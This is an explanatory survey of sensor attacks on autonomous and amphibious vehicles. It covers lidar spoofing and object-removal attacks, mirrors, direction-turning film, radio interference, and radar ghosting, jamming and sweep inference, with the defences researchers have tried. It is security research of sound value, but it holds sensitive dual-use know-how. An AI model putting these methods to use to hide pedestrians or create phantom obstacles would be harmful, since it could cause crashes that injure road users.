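# Attacks on autonomous and amphibious vehicles beyond the camera

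## What autonomous vehicles sense and where an attacker can interfere

Software, rather than a person on board, controls how an autonomous vehicle moves. Driverless taxis are the most familiar kind, but the term also covers ground delivery robots, uncrewed boats, underwater vehicles, and amphibious vehicles, which travel both on land and on or in water. The software gets all its information about the world from sensors such as cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses), satellite positioning, and radio and data links. If a measurement is false, the vehicle may brake unnecessarily, hit something or leave its course, even if all its parts are working properly.

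Measurements can be wrong by accident or because someone falsified them. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can feed it false data, block its data or take control of it.

### Driverless vehicles in late 2026

Driverless cars are now an ordinary sight in some cities. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At the end of that October, it was operating in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as next (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The company reports more than half a million rides a week. Hubbard's analysis of California regulators' data shows 1,528,823 driverless rides in that state in September, or roughly 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But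 Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Chinese companies operate on a similar scale. Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026), an article about the robotaxi company Pony.ai, reports that the company had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September. Its competitor WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries at the end of July, and Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October.

Autonomous vehicles still misread roads even when no one is attacking them. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had driven into an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued service on surface streets (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*).

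### What the sensors measure

A car's sensors observe either its surroundings or its own position and motion. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, by Chi, Msahli and colleagues, also uses this division.

Cameras belong to the first group. They record colour and texture, which a vehicle needs to read signs and traffic lights, but a single flat image does not directly contain distances, and image quality drops in poor light. Lidar measures distance by sweeping laser pulses around the vehicle and timing their echoes. Each echo becomes a point in three-dimensional space, and the points from one scan form a point cloud, from which software can work out an object's distance, size and shape. Lidar works in bright sunlight, but rain, snow and fog degrade it.

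Radar does a similar job with radio waves. The millimetre-wave radar in cars measures distance and speed, typically out to about 200 metres, and works well in rain and snow. Many cars without self-driving ability also have it, because automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control rely on it. Ultrasonic sensors time echoes of high-pitched sound. They are accurate only over short distances and lose precision at speed, so carmakers use them mostly for parking.

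In the second group, a receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, computes the vehicle's position from the arrival times of satellite signals. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure how the vehicle speeds up, slows down and turns. The IMU needs no outside signal, so it is useful in tunnels, but small errors add up when software calculates a position from its readings alone. Many vehicles also count the turns of their wheels.

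Designers combine these sensors because each fails under different conditions. The software can also give a detection more weight when lidar and camera both register an obstacle in the same place. But designers choose different sets of sensors. Chi and colleagues contrast Tesla's Autopilot, which relies mainly on cameras, with Waymo's cars, which add lidar. An attack on lidar therefore doesn't threaten cars without it, and a car that relies on one kind of sensor has less to check that sensor against.

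### One moment of driving

Suppose a driverless car is following a van and the van begins to brake. In most published designs, the car responds through a fixed sequence of stages.

In the first step, sensing, the lidar produces a new point cloud in which some of the points lie on the van's rear doors. The radar returns an echo with a distance and a closing speed, and the cameras capture images in which the brake lights are on. GNSS and the IMU provide the car's own position and motion. The points, echoes and pixels have not yet been identified as a van.

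Perception software turns this data into a list of surrounding objects. Neural networks group the points and pixels that belong to the same object and output a box labelled with its type, size and position, such as a vehicle 20 metres ahead. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. A tracker then matches the box with boxes from earlier scans to estimate the object's speed and path, and to keep the object on the list if a single scan misses it.

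Localisation runs alongside perception and estimates the car's position and heading. An ordinary satellite fix is often too coarse to show which lane a car is in, so cars compare their sensor data with a detailed map made in advance. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, point out that self-driving cars depend so heavily on fusion because they need lane-level precision.

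The prediction stage uses the tracked objects to forecast where each will be over the next few seconds. Here it forecasts that the gap to the van will close. The planning stage uses that forecast, the car's place on the map and the route to the destination to produce a trajectory, which in this case keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. The control stage converts the trajectory into commands for the brakes and steering. In a car, such commands commonly travel over the CAN bus, the shared wiring and message format that the car's control computers use to exchange messages. The car slows, the sensors measure the changed scene, and the cycle starts again.

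The later stages mostly work from the output of the earlier ones. A planner that receives a list of objects with a van on it cannot check the road itself, so it will treat an invented van like a real one. However, Zhang and colleagues stress that an error matters for safety only if it survives fusion and the later stages and changes how the vehicle moves, a result they call an end-to-end effect.

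Some developers have replaced much of this chain with one large neural network that converts sensor data into driving actions. Zhang and colleagues exclude such designs from their analysis, so their findings on how errors spread may not apply to them.

### How far the vehicles share a design

Zhang and colleagues compare self-driving cars with ground robots and aerial drones and find the same basic stages in all of them, though each machine needs different information. A ground robot typically works in places without lanes or traffic rules. It estimates its movement from wheel sensors and its IMU, often with help from cameras or lidar, then plans a path to a known goal and changes the path when something is in the way. A car must also track other road users and predict what they will do, so attacks that corrupt these predictions have less to target in a simple ground robot. Drones depend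 on the IMU to stay stable in the air. PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, runs its lowest-level controllers 400 times a second.

Uncrewed surface vessels need the same broad functions but use a different mix of data. They rely heavily on radar and GNSS, and many also receive AIS, the automatic identification system by which ships broadcast their identity, position and course. Underwater vehicles differ more because satellite signals do not reach a submerged receiver. They estimate their position from motion sensors and sound, and correct the estimate when they surface.

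An amphibious vehicle has to operate on land and on water, and some of its sensors are less useful in one setting than in the other. Wheel rotation is a fair measure of distance on a road but nearly worthless once the vehicle floats. A GNSS receiver does the same job in both settings, so interference with satellite signals is a concern for cars, boats and amphibious vehicles.

### Camera attacks and the surfaces that remain

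Cameras are the best-known target. Research on physical attacks against neural networks began with images, usually using printed patches, and the results are easy to show to a lay audience. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) collects many examples. In one, an object detector misidentified altered stop signs. In another, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80. Others have shown fake pedestrians on electronic displays, or put dirt-like patterns on the road that pull a lane-centring system to one side.

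Researchers keep finding new weaknesses of this kind. A team led by computer scientist Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made stereo cameras, which estimate depth by comparing two images, underestimate the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger braking. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, the stripes of an ordinary fence can confuse such systems even without an attacker.

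Once the camera is set aside, a good deal of attack surface remains.

| Surface | What the vehicle takes from it | Where a false value enters |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Distances to surrounding surfaces | Perception, and localisation if the vehicle matches scans to a map |
| Radar and ultrasonic sensors | Distance to objects, and from radar also speed | Perception |
| GNSS | Position and time | Localisation |
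| IMU | Acceleration and turning | Localisation and control |
| V2X (radio messages between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside equipment) and AIS | Other vehicles' reports about themselves | Perception, prediction or planning |
| Remote services | Maps, software updates, help from staff | Localisation, planning, or the software itself |
| CAN bus | Readings and commands inside a car | Control |

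Sensor fusion is also a target, because an attacker who knows how a vehicle weights its sensors can attack the one it relies on most. Fusion is not in the table because it has no outside signal of its own.

### Kinds of attack

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. Jamming means sending enough noise that the receiver loses the real signal. If an attacker jams a boat that steers by GPS, its receiver typically stops giving a position, and the software can detect the loss and switch to a backup. If the attacker spoofs the signal instead, the receiver keeps giving positions that look normal but are wrong, and the boat may follow them without raising an alarm. Spoofing is usually harder because the false signal has to be convincing.

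Attacks on perception can create ghost objects or remove real ones. A ghost object is something the vehicle detects that does not exist, such as a phantom car that makes a robotaxi stop in moving traffic. Object removal makes the vehicle miss a real object, such as a pedestrian on a crossing. A ghost tends to cause sudden braking, which Rampazzi notes is a hazard for the vehicles behind, while removal can let the vehicle drive into a person or an obstacle. Spoofing can create ghosts, but its false signals can also hide real objects, so removal does not require jamming.

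Attacks also differ in whether they use signals or physical objects. In a signal attack, the attacker sends light, radio waves or sound into the sensor, for example laser pulses that a lidar records as echoes. In a physical-object attack, the attacker places an object in the scene. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which 3D-printed polyhedrons led lidar-based detectors to report vehicles. The laser pulses make the lidar's measurement false, whereas the lidar measures the polyhedron's surface correctly but the software misinterprets its shape. A defence that looks for suspicious pulses would therefore not detect the polyhedron.

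Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's internal design, especially the structure and parameters of its neural networks, and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage, while a black-box attack is carried out without that knowledge. Baidu has published the code of its Apollo driving platform, so attackers can study how it works internally, but the networks in most commercial cars are secret. Many of the strongest known methods need white-box access, so laboratory results may not apply to cars on the road.

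However, secrecy gives only partial protection. Chi and colleagues assume that an attacker can observe a car's make and physical features, look up its sensors, perhaps buy the same ones, and practise on an open-source model that does the same job. Gupta and Passerone cite a black-box attack by Liu and Hu in which the attacker saw only each model's final answer but found a single object design that misled seven 3D-recognition models. Many researchers test such attacks in simulators or on open-source systems because these are cheaper than real cars and allow more trials. Success in these tests is weaker evidence than success against a moving vehicle, where weather, light and viewing angle change.

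Attacks also differ in how the attacker reaches the vehicle. An attacker at the roadside only needs to be within range, for example to aim a laser at a passing car's lidar. Other attacks require access to the vehicle, for instance to connect a device to its wiring and send false messages on the CAN bus. A network attack can come from far away through a service the vehicle relies on, and one flaw in that service may expose every vehicle in a fleet that uses it. Driverless fleets routinely use such connections. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, or about four for every hundred rides.

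## Lidar: false points, missing objects and altered surfaces

A lidar's detector responds to any light pulse of the right wavelength, so an attacker at the roadside can use a laser to interfere with the sensor without touching the car or its software. Most known lidar attacks exploit this. Others disturb the sensor's electronics or change the surfaces that its light bounces off or passes through.

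### From time to distance

The most common type of lidar measures the time of flight of each pulse directly, according to Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of 19 physical attacks on lidar. During the delay between pulse and echo, the light travels to the object and back, so the formula divides by two:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). If a return arrives 100 nanoseconds after the pulse left, the lidar records a point 0.3 × 100 / 2 = 15 metres away. An attacker who can make a false pulse arrive 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires also creates a point at 15 metres, even if the road there is empty. Each extra nanosecond moves the point another 15 centimetres away.

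Timing also sets the direction of a false point. A scanning lidar assigns each point the direction it was aiming at that moment, regardless of where the light came from. To draw a particular shape, an attacker therefore has to know both where the lidar is in its scan and when it will fire next.

The simplest attack is to wait for a lidar pulse and immediately send back a copy. If the attacker is 30 metres away, the pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to arrive and the copy takes another 100 to return, so the lidar records a point at the attacker's position. Delaying the copy moves the point further away, but an attacker who waits for the pulse cannot make the point appear closer than 30 metres. A point at 15 metres requires a return after only 100 nanoseconds, so the attacker would have to fire at the same instant as the lidar, which is possible only if the lidar's firing times are predictable.

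### Ghost objects

Petit and colleagues showed in 2015 that a lidar accepts replayed pulses. Two years later, Shin and colleagues made false points appear closer to the sensor than the attacker was. A few false points become a ghost object only if the perception software reports them as one.

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues found that neural-network object detection made it hard to create a false obstacle by spoofing alone. They therefore studied the internals of Baidu's Apollo platform and calculated which pattern of points its software would report as an obstacle. The false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres in front of the car, according to the survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). Another survey, *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), gives the claimed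 success rate as 75%.

A year later, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, fooled detectors without inside knowledge of how they worked. They attacked a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar and could place at most 200 stable false points. This was enough because real cars produce very few points when they are far away or mostly hidden. A detector that has learned to recognise such cars may also mistake a sparse cluster of false points on open road for a car.

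Both attacks are now mostly of historical interest. For years researchers tested almost nothing but the VLP-16, a 2016 model with 16 laser channels and a regular firing pattern. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) was the first large comparison, covering nine lidars from older and newer generations and three types of object detector trained on five datasets. Many newer lidars randomise the intervals between their pulses. Manufacturers introduced this to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, but it also keeps an attacker from accurately predicting when each pulse will fire. If the firing time varies by as little as 20 nanoseconds, points meant to form a flat surface scatter over 3 metres of depth.

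According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, the comparison found that newer lidars effectively deter fake-object attacks. Protection on the road therefore depends on which sensors are in use. Of the nine models Guesmi and Shafique list, five of the six newer ones have timing randomisation, while none of the three older ones, all from Velodyne, has it.

*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for testing perception software against simulated lidar attacks, cites work in which attackers injected thousands of points per frame (one complete scan), compared with 200 in 2020. It assumes an attacker who stands at the roadside and needs only the lidar's published scan pattern. However, that pattern does not show exactly when each pulse fires if the lidar uses random timing.

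### Why nearby ghosts are harder

A ghost close to the car is more dangerous than a distant one because the car has less time to react, but it is also harder to create. This is partly because of the timing problem described above, since an attacker must correctly predict the lidar's timing to place a point closer to the car than the attacker is.

The other reason is that a car takes up more of the lidar's view at close range. A car 1.8 metres wide fills about 5 degrees of the view at 20 metres, but about 20 degrees at 5 metres. It should also return roughly 16 times as many points at 5 metres, since the number of laser beams that hit a surface grows with the inverse square of the distance. A sparse cluster of points can therefore pass for a distant car but has too few points to look like a nearby one.

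Zhang and colleagues conclude that ghosts closer than 5 metres are still difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors, because attackers can control only a limited number of points within a narrow angle. This is consistent with the 2019 ghost at 2 to 8 metres, which involved an older sensor and a pattern calculated for one particular detector.

Measurements on a moving car support the same conclusion. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues made a nonexistent wall appear to the lidar at a fixed place in front of a car driving at 60 km/h. The car carried a Velodyne VLP-32c, an older lidar with a predictable scan. When the car was 20 to 30 metres from that place, the attack produced 1,016 points on average, spread over about 10 degrees. Within 10 metres, it produced only 410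 points over less than 5 degrees, whereas a real wall would have filled more of the view as the car approached.

### Making real objects disappear

An attacker can also hide a real object by overwriting its echoes, because a missing echo triggers no warning. If a pulse does not come back, a lidar system treats the space as empty, even if the real cause is a transparent or light-absorbing surface (Kim and Kaur, 2024, *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*).

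*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that hides objects by exploiting the lidar's minimum range. Lidars discard anything that seems closer than this limit, which is 1 metre for the VLP-16. The researchers sent false echoes that corresponded to shorter distances. The lidar recorded the stronger false echo in place of the real one and then discarded it, leaving no point where the object stood. The attacker doesn't have to imitate an object's shape, but the false echo has to arrive within about 7 nanoseconds of the lidar firing to seem closer than 1 metre. Randomizing the timing of the lidar's pulses therefore stops the attack.

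It does not stop the cruder high-frequency removal attack, which *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* introduced. The attacker does not try to match the lidar's timing and sends pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar does. Almost every measurement then picks up several false returns, so the distances in that part of the scan become random and the points no longer form a car or a person. In that study, the attack made five sedans undetectable. The effect is close to jamming, except that the lidar keeps producing points and so may appear to be working.

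Some newer lidars also use pulse fingerprinting. At least two such models send two pulses for each measurement, vary the gap between them, and accept an echo only if the gap matches. Like random timing, this feature was meant to prevent interference between lidars, but it also rejects most of an attacker's pulses. The original high-frequency attack got past it only 2.1% of the time.

Sato and colleagues looked for the reason it ever got past at all. A lidar has to allow for small measurement errors, so it accepts any gap within a certain tolerance, and a fast enough stream of false pulses will sometimes match by chance. In the ideal case,

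chance of success = tolerance / interval between attack pulses,

up to a maximum of 1. A faster stream should therefore always win, but a laser driven that fast overheats and becomes too weak to drown out the real echo. The researchers' answer, the adaptive high-frequency removal attack, sends its fastest pulses only while the lidar is scanning the object to be hidden and lets the laser cool for the rest of the rotation. For this the attacker needs a rough idea of where the lidar is pointing, though not of when each pulse will leave.

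In indoor tests with stationary equipment, the adaptive attack removed all the points from a Hesai AT128 and 96% from a Hesai XT32 within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. The older method never removed more than about 20% of the points on either sensor. Outdoors, the adaptive attack hid a car 12 metres from the XT32 with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. The attack works well only in a narrow window, which is enough to hide a pedestrian or a car but not a whole street. Widening the window to 60 degrees cut the removal rate on the XT32 to 38%, because the laser had less time to cool.

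### Tests at driving speed

Most of these results come from stationary sensors. In the earlier experiments that Sato and colleagues list, no target moved faster than 5 km/h relative to the attacker and no attack reached further than 15 metres. A real car approaches quickly, and at 100 metres a small aiming error makes the beam miss the lidar by metres.

To test whether removal still works under these conditions, the researchers rented a private road and built a spoofer that automatically tracks an approaching lidar. They placed it 2 metres from the driving lane and put a pedestrian 10 metres from it, also beside the lane. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards them from about 110 metres away, four times at each of six speeds between 10 and 60 km/h.

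They ran the original high-frequency attack against a Livox Horizon, a newer lidar without fingerprinting, and the adaptive attack against the AT128, which has it. The table shows the results at 60 km/h. It also shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack, calculated from the study's detection rates.

| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: missed without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: missed without attack |
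|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon results, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres without an attack, but under attack it almost never did until the car was within 20 metres. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so a car at that speed would probably detect the pedestrian too late to stop. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

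The AT128 results are weaker than the headline figures suggest. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres it succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian at least as often without the attack. In the closest band, the pedestrian was easier to detect under attack than without it, which suggests that the figures from a handful of runs are noisy. The researchers attribute much of the decline to their equipment, which often failed to pick up the lidar's light and then did not fire. They expect better equipment to solve this but have not shown it. For now, the evidence that fingerprinting fails is good for a stationary lidar and mixed for a moving one.

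The same study also tested attacks on a self-driving vehicle, a small development platform with a VLP-32c lidar and the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. Normally, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Under the high-frequency attack, it did not detect the mock car and drove into it. In another run, it stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted.

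For safety, the researchers limited the vehicle to 5 km/h in the removal test, and it reached 15 km/h in the ghost test. They consider similar crashes at high speed very likely. But a human drove in all the 60 km/h runs, and the self-driving vehicle had an older lidar, so no single experiment combined high speed, a newer sensor and automated control. Commercial robotaxis may also have countermeasures. Before publishing, the researchers warned companies that use lidar in highly automated cars.

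### Interference with the sensor's electronics

Like lasers, strong radio-frequency interference can corrupt a lidar's point cloud. It can disturb the circuits that amplify faint echoes, the parts that steer the beam and the small sensors that monitor the lidar's condition. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes four possible effects. Interference can introduce errors into the measured distances, displace or erase an object's points, or create false points whose position and pattern the attacker controls. It can also shut the lidar down, and the sensor then stays off after the attack ends until it is restarted.

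The abstract in Security Boulevard's *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports tests on five commercial lidars and feasibility tests with moving ones. The lidars were vulnerable even though manufacturers put such sensors through strict electromagnetic compatibility tests, which check that a device keeps working near other electronics. Each design has its own weak points, so the attacker needs to know which model the car uses and may study a similar unit beforehand.

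Of the four effects, a shutdown is probably the easiest for a car to notice, since the data stops. Displaced points can more easily go unnoticed. A manufacturer cannot block the interference by narrowing the angle from which the lidar accepts light, because the interference reaches the circuits without passing through the optics.

### Shaped objects, mirrors and film

Some surfaces can also make a lidar produce a misleading point cloud from its own light alone. Random pulse timing and pulse fingerprints don't help in these cases, because every echo really does come from the lidar's own pulses.

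Some attackers design an object whose shape confuses the detector, like the 3D-printed polyhedrons in the previous section. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* describes researchers placing a specially shaped object on a vehicle's roof. The object hid the whole vehicle from lidar perception 80% of the time.

A flat mirror needs no such design work. When a pulse hits the mirror, it reflects onto another object and returns by the same route. The lidar calculates distance as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it places the point behind the mirror, at a distance equal to the whole path from the lidar to the object. If a mirror stands 10 metres ahead and reflects the beam onto a parked car 8 metres to the side, the lidar reports a surface 18 metres straight ahead. A mirror can also hide the part of an object that it covers. If it reflects the beam into open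 space, no echo returns and the points for that part are missing.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, studied both effects. The later version, in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), reports tests on a full-size automated driving system running Autoware. A 0.18-square-metre mirror, about 42 centimetres on each side, costs less than $60 and produced false detections that the software classified as a vehicle 74% of the time. Such detections could trigger emergency braking. Current driving simulators do not model mirror reflections, so a developer who tests only in simulation would miss the problem. The researchers therefore also measured how the position and number of false points depend on distance, angle and mirror size.

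In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues exploit gaps in a point cloud. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves an area without points behind it, like a shadow, and detectors learn to associate this gap with an object. The researchers created a gap of the right shape by covering part of the ground with material that a lidar can hardly detect, and detectors reported an object that was not there. Their physical tests covered distances from 1 to 14 metres.

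The most recent of these attacks is the Perspective-Shift Attack, which Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented at USENIX's VehicleSec symposium in August 2026, where it won the best paper award. The attack covers the window of a lidar or camera with direction-turning film, a transparent material that bends light by a fixed angle. Because the sensor's software doesn't account for the bend, the measured distances remain about right but the directions are wrong. With a shift of 20 degrees, an object 30 metres straight ahead would appear about 10 metres to one side.

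The researchers tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on a research vehicle. A 20-degree shift seriously disrupted camera-based lane detection and lidar odometry, which estimates the car's movement by comparing successive scans. Such errors could take the car into the opposite lane. Object detectors put objects in the wrong places, but their confidence scores barely fell, so a monitoring system that only checks for a drop in confidence would probably miss the problem.

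*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) points out that someone has to stick the film onto the sensor by hand, which is the attack's main weakness. Both sensors are on the outside of the car, so this is feasible while it is parked. However, staff who clean or inspect a fleet vehicle may find the film, whereas a roadside laser leaves nothing on the car.

### Checking the point cloud

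Sato and colleagues urge manufacturers to make random timing and fingerprints stronger, but there is a physical limit. A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses per measurement, and doubling the pulses doubles the average laser power, which may harm people's eyes. Using more of the available power for authentication also shortens the lidar's range.

In 2017, Shin and colleagues suggested other hardware changes, such as several lidars with overlapping views, a narrower receiving angle and pulses sent in random directions. They acknowledged that these measures fall short. Overlapping lidars can interfere with one another, and a determined attacker could aim a spoofer at each.

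Software can instead check whether a reported object is physically possible. A real car stops the laser, so there should be few or no points directly behind it, while a simple ghost leaves the road behind it visible. A supposedly nearby car is also suspicious if it has as few points as a distant or half-hidden one. The defences CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher use such shadow and occlusion patterns against ghosts like those of 2019 and 2020.

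However, all three failed against the frustum attack, according to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced this attack in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. It fools lidar and camera together by placing false points along the line of sight to a real object. The false shadows created by Kobayashi and colleagues also show why a gap in the points is poor evidence of a solid object. They propose a check called BB-Validator, which stopped their attack every time with little loss of detection accuracy. Checks on reported objects do little against attacks that remove objects, because the system never reports a hidden pedestrian.

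The most practical defence against object removal by high-frequency pulses may be to detect the attack. Sato and colleagues argue that the random scatter it leaves should not be hard to spot, for example by measuring how disordered the points are. The car could then slow down, as a human driver should in poor visibility. This would prevent some crashes, but it would also let an attacker slow traffic at will.

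Recovering the hidden scene is much harder, because once the distances are random, the point cloud no longer contains the information needed to reconstruct the pedestrian. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) therefore uses the full waveform, the complete record of the light that reached the detector over time. A lidar normally reduces this record to a few points and discards the rest. The paper proposes training a neural network to find the real echo among the false ones before this reduction, so the sensor must give the software access to the raw signal.

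## Radar and ultrasonic sensors

Radar attacks can affect ordinary cars as well as driverless ones, because automatic emergency braking relies on radar. A false reading could trigger the brakes or prevent them from engaging. Radar suits emergency braking because it measures an object's relative speed in a single frame, which a camera cannot do. Carmakers also use radar for blind-spot and lane-change warnings.

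Researchers have studied attacks on radar much less than attacks on lidar, but this is not evidence that radar is safer. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, list 48 studies of attacks on perception: 17 on cameras, 17 on lidar, 7 on radar and 7 on sensor fusion. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists five papers on radar attacks and about 18 on lidar attacks. Cost may be one reason for the gap. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, expect a full-scale version of their attack to need equipment worth tens of thousands of dollars.

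### Distance and speed from a frequency sweep

Most car radars are frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radars, which transmit continuously instead of timing separate pulses. The signal's frequency rises steadily in repeated sweeps, each typically lasting tens of microseconds (millionths of a second).

An echo is a delayed copy of the sweep. By the time it returns, the outgoing signal has reached a higher frequency. The radar mixes the two signals to obtain the difference between their frequencies, which grows with distance:

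distance = speed of light × frequency difference / (2 × sweep rate)

The sweep rate is how fast the signal's frequency rises. Suppose it rises by 20 megahertz (MHz) every microsecond and a car is 75 metres ahead. The echo takes half a microsecond to make the 150-metre round trip, and in that time the outgoing signal's frequency rises by 10 MHz. A radar that measures a 10 MHz difference between the outgoing signal and the echo therefore reports an object at 75 metres.

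To measure speed, the radar sends a series of identical sweeps, often 256, which together make up one frame. If the car ahead is moving, the phase of its echo (the point the wave has reached in its cycle) changes slightly from one sweep to the next:

speed = phase change × wavelength / (4π × time between sweeps)

At 77 gigahertz (GHz), a common frequency for car radar, the wavelength is about 3.9 millimetres. A car closing at 10 metres per second comes 0.2 millimetres nearer in 20 microseconds. This shortens the signal's round trip by 0.4 millimetres, about a tenth of a wavelength, which the radar can measure.

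The software then arranges the echoes on a grid of distances and speeds and looks for peaks. Because some parts of the grid contain more clutter than others, the software usually compares each cell with the average level around it and reports an object only where the cell is well above that average. An attacker can exploit this comparison to hide an object.

### Creating and hiding objects

An attacker can create a ghost by transmitting a copy of the victim's sweep, delayed to match the chosen distance. As with lidar, a timing error of 20 nanoseconds moves the ghost by 3 metres. The attacker also has to falsify the speed, because a ghost that approaches with a measured speed of zero would be easy to reject. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used a single rogue radar to falsify distance and speed together, so that the ghost moved as a real vehicle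 could.

Early radar attack experiments were far from road conditions. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) point out in *TileMask* that the radar was stationary in some and connected by cable to the attacker's device in others. The later attacks described in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) were wireless and targeted automotive-grade radars at 76–78 GHz. They created several moving ghost objects and used noise to hide real ones.

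An attacker can also send the victim's signal back to it. In *mmSpoof*, Vennam, Jain and colleagues (2023) built a device that receives the radar's sweep, shifts its frequency and reflects it. The radar calculates distance from a frequency difference, so the shift changes the distance it calculates. In the example above, a shift of 4 MHz would move the reflection by 30 metres. Depending on the direction of the shift, the ghost can appear further away than the device or nearer, whereas a copied lidar pulse cannot appear nearer.

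The researchers tested the device in realistic driving scenarios with commercial radars. The 2025 survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* gives the device's range as more than 100 metres. In UC San Diego's *Team Develops New Attacker Device to Improve Autonomous Car Safety*, Vennam says that anyone can build the prototype from off-the-shelf parts. This makes cost a weaker barrier than the figure from Hunt and colleagues suggests.

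Jamming is the crudest way to hide an object. In 2016, the security researchers Chen Yan, Wenyuan Xu and Jianhao Liu used it to blind the radar of a Tesla Model S. An attacker doesn't need much power, because the radar's own signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, while the attacker's signal travels only one way.

### Inferring the sweep pattern

Many radar attacks are white-box attacks in the sense that the attacker already knows the sweep pattern. For example, *Who is in Control?* (2020) assumes that the attacker knows which radar the car uses and therefore its sweep rate, sweeps per frame and frame timing. A black-box attacker has to infer these from the signal.

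MadRadar records the victim's transmissions and plots their frequency against time. Each sweep appears as a sloping line. The slope gives the sweep rate, and the spacing between lines gives the time between sweeps. The system also compares several frames to predict when the next one will start. It needs about six frames, which take roughly 0.2 seconds at the 33 frames per second that Hunt and colleagues assumed.

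With this information, the system can add, remove or move an object. To remove a car, it transmits a slightly smeared imitation of the car's echo. The smear raises the average signal level around the car on the radar's grid, so the real echo no longer stands out. To move the car, the system removes it and creates a ghost elsewhere.

The removal attack is hard to notice because it barely raises the overall noise level. Standard filters against interference from other radars would probably miss it too, because the false signal resembles an ordinary echo at the stage where the filters operate.

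In simulations at 77 GHz, more than 90% of the frames under attack contained a successful ghost. Of these ghosts, 90% were within 1.3 metres of the intended distance and 0.12 metres per second of the intended speed. Removal worked mainly on cars more than about 25 metres from the victim, because the real echo was stronger than the attacker's signal at closer range. With the 20-metre braking distance that Sato and colleagues give for 60 km/h, a car that first detects an obstacle at 25 metres would have about 0.3 seconds before it must start braking.

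The physical tests were less realistic in that both the attacker's equipment and the victim radar ran at 1.5 GHz, because the available hardware could not reach 77 GHz. This made the measurements much coarser, and 90% of the ghosts were within 9.7 metres of the intended distance.

In one test, a real car drove away from a stationary radar at about 9 metres per second. When the car was about 50 metres away, the removal attack began and the radar immediately stopped detecting it. In another test, the radar registered a departing car as approaching.

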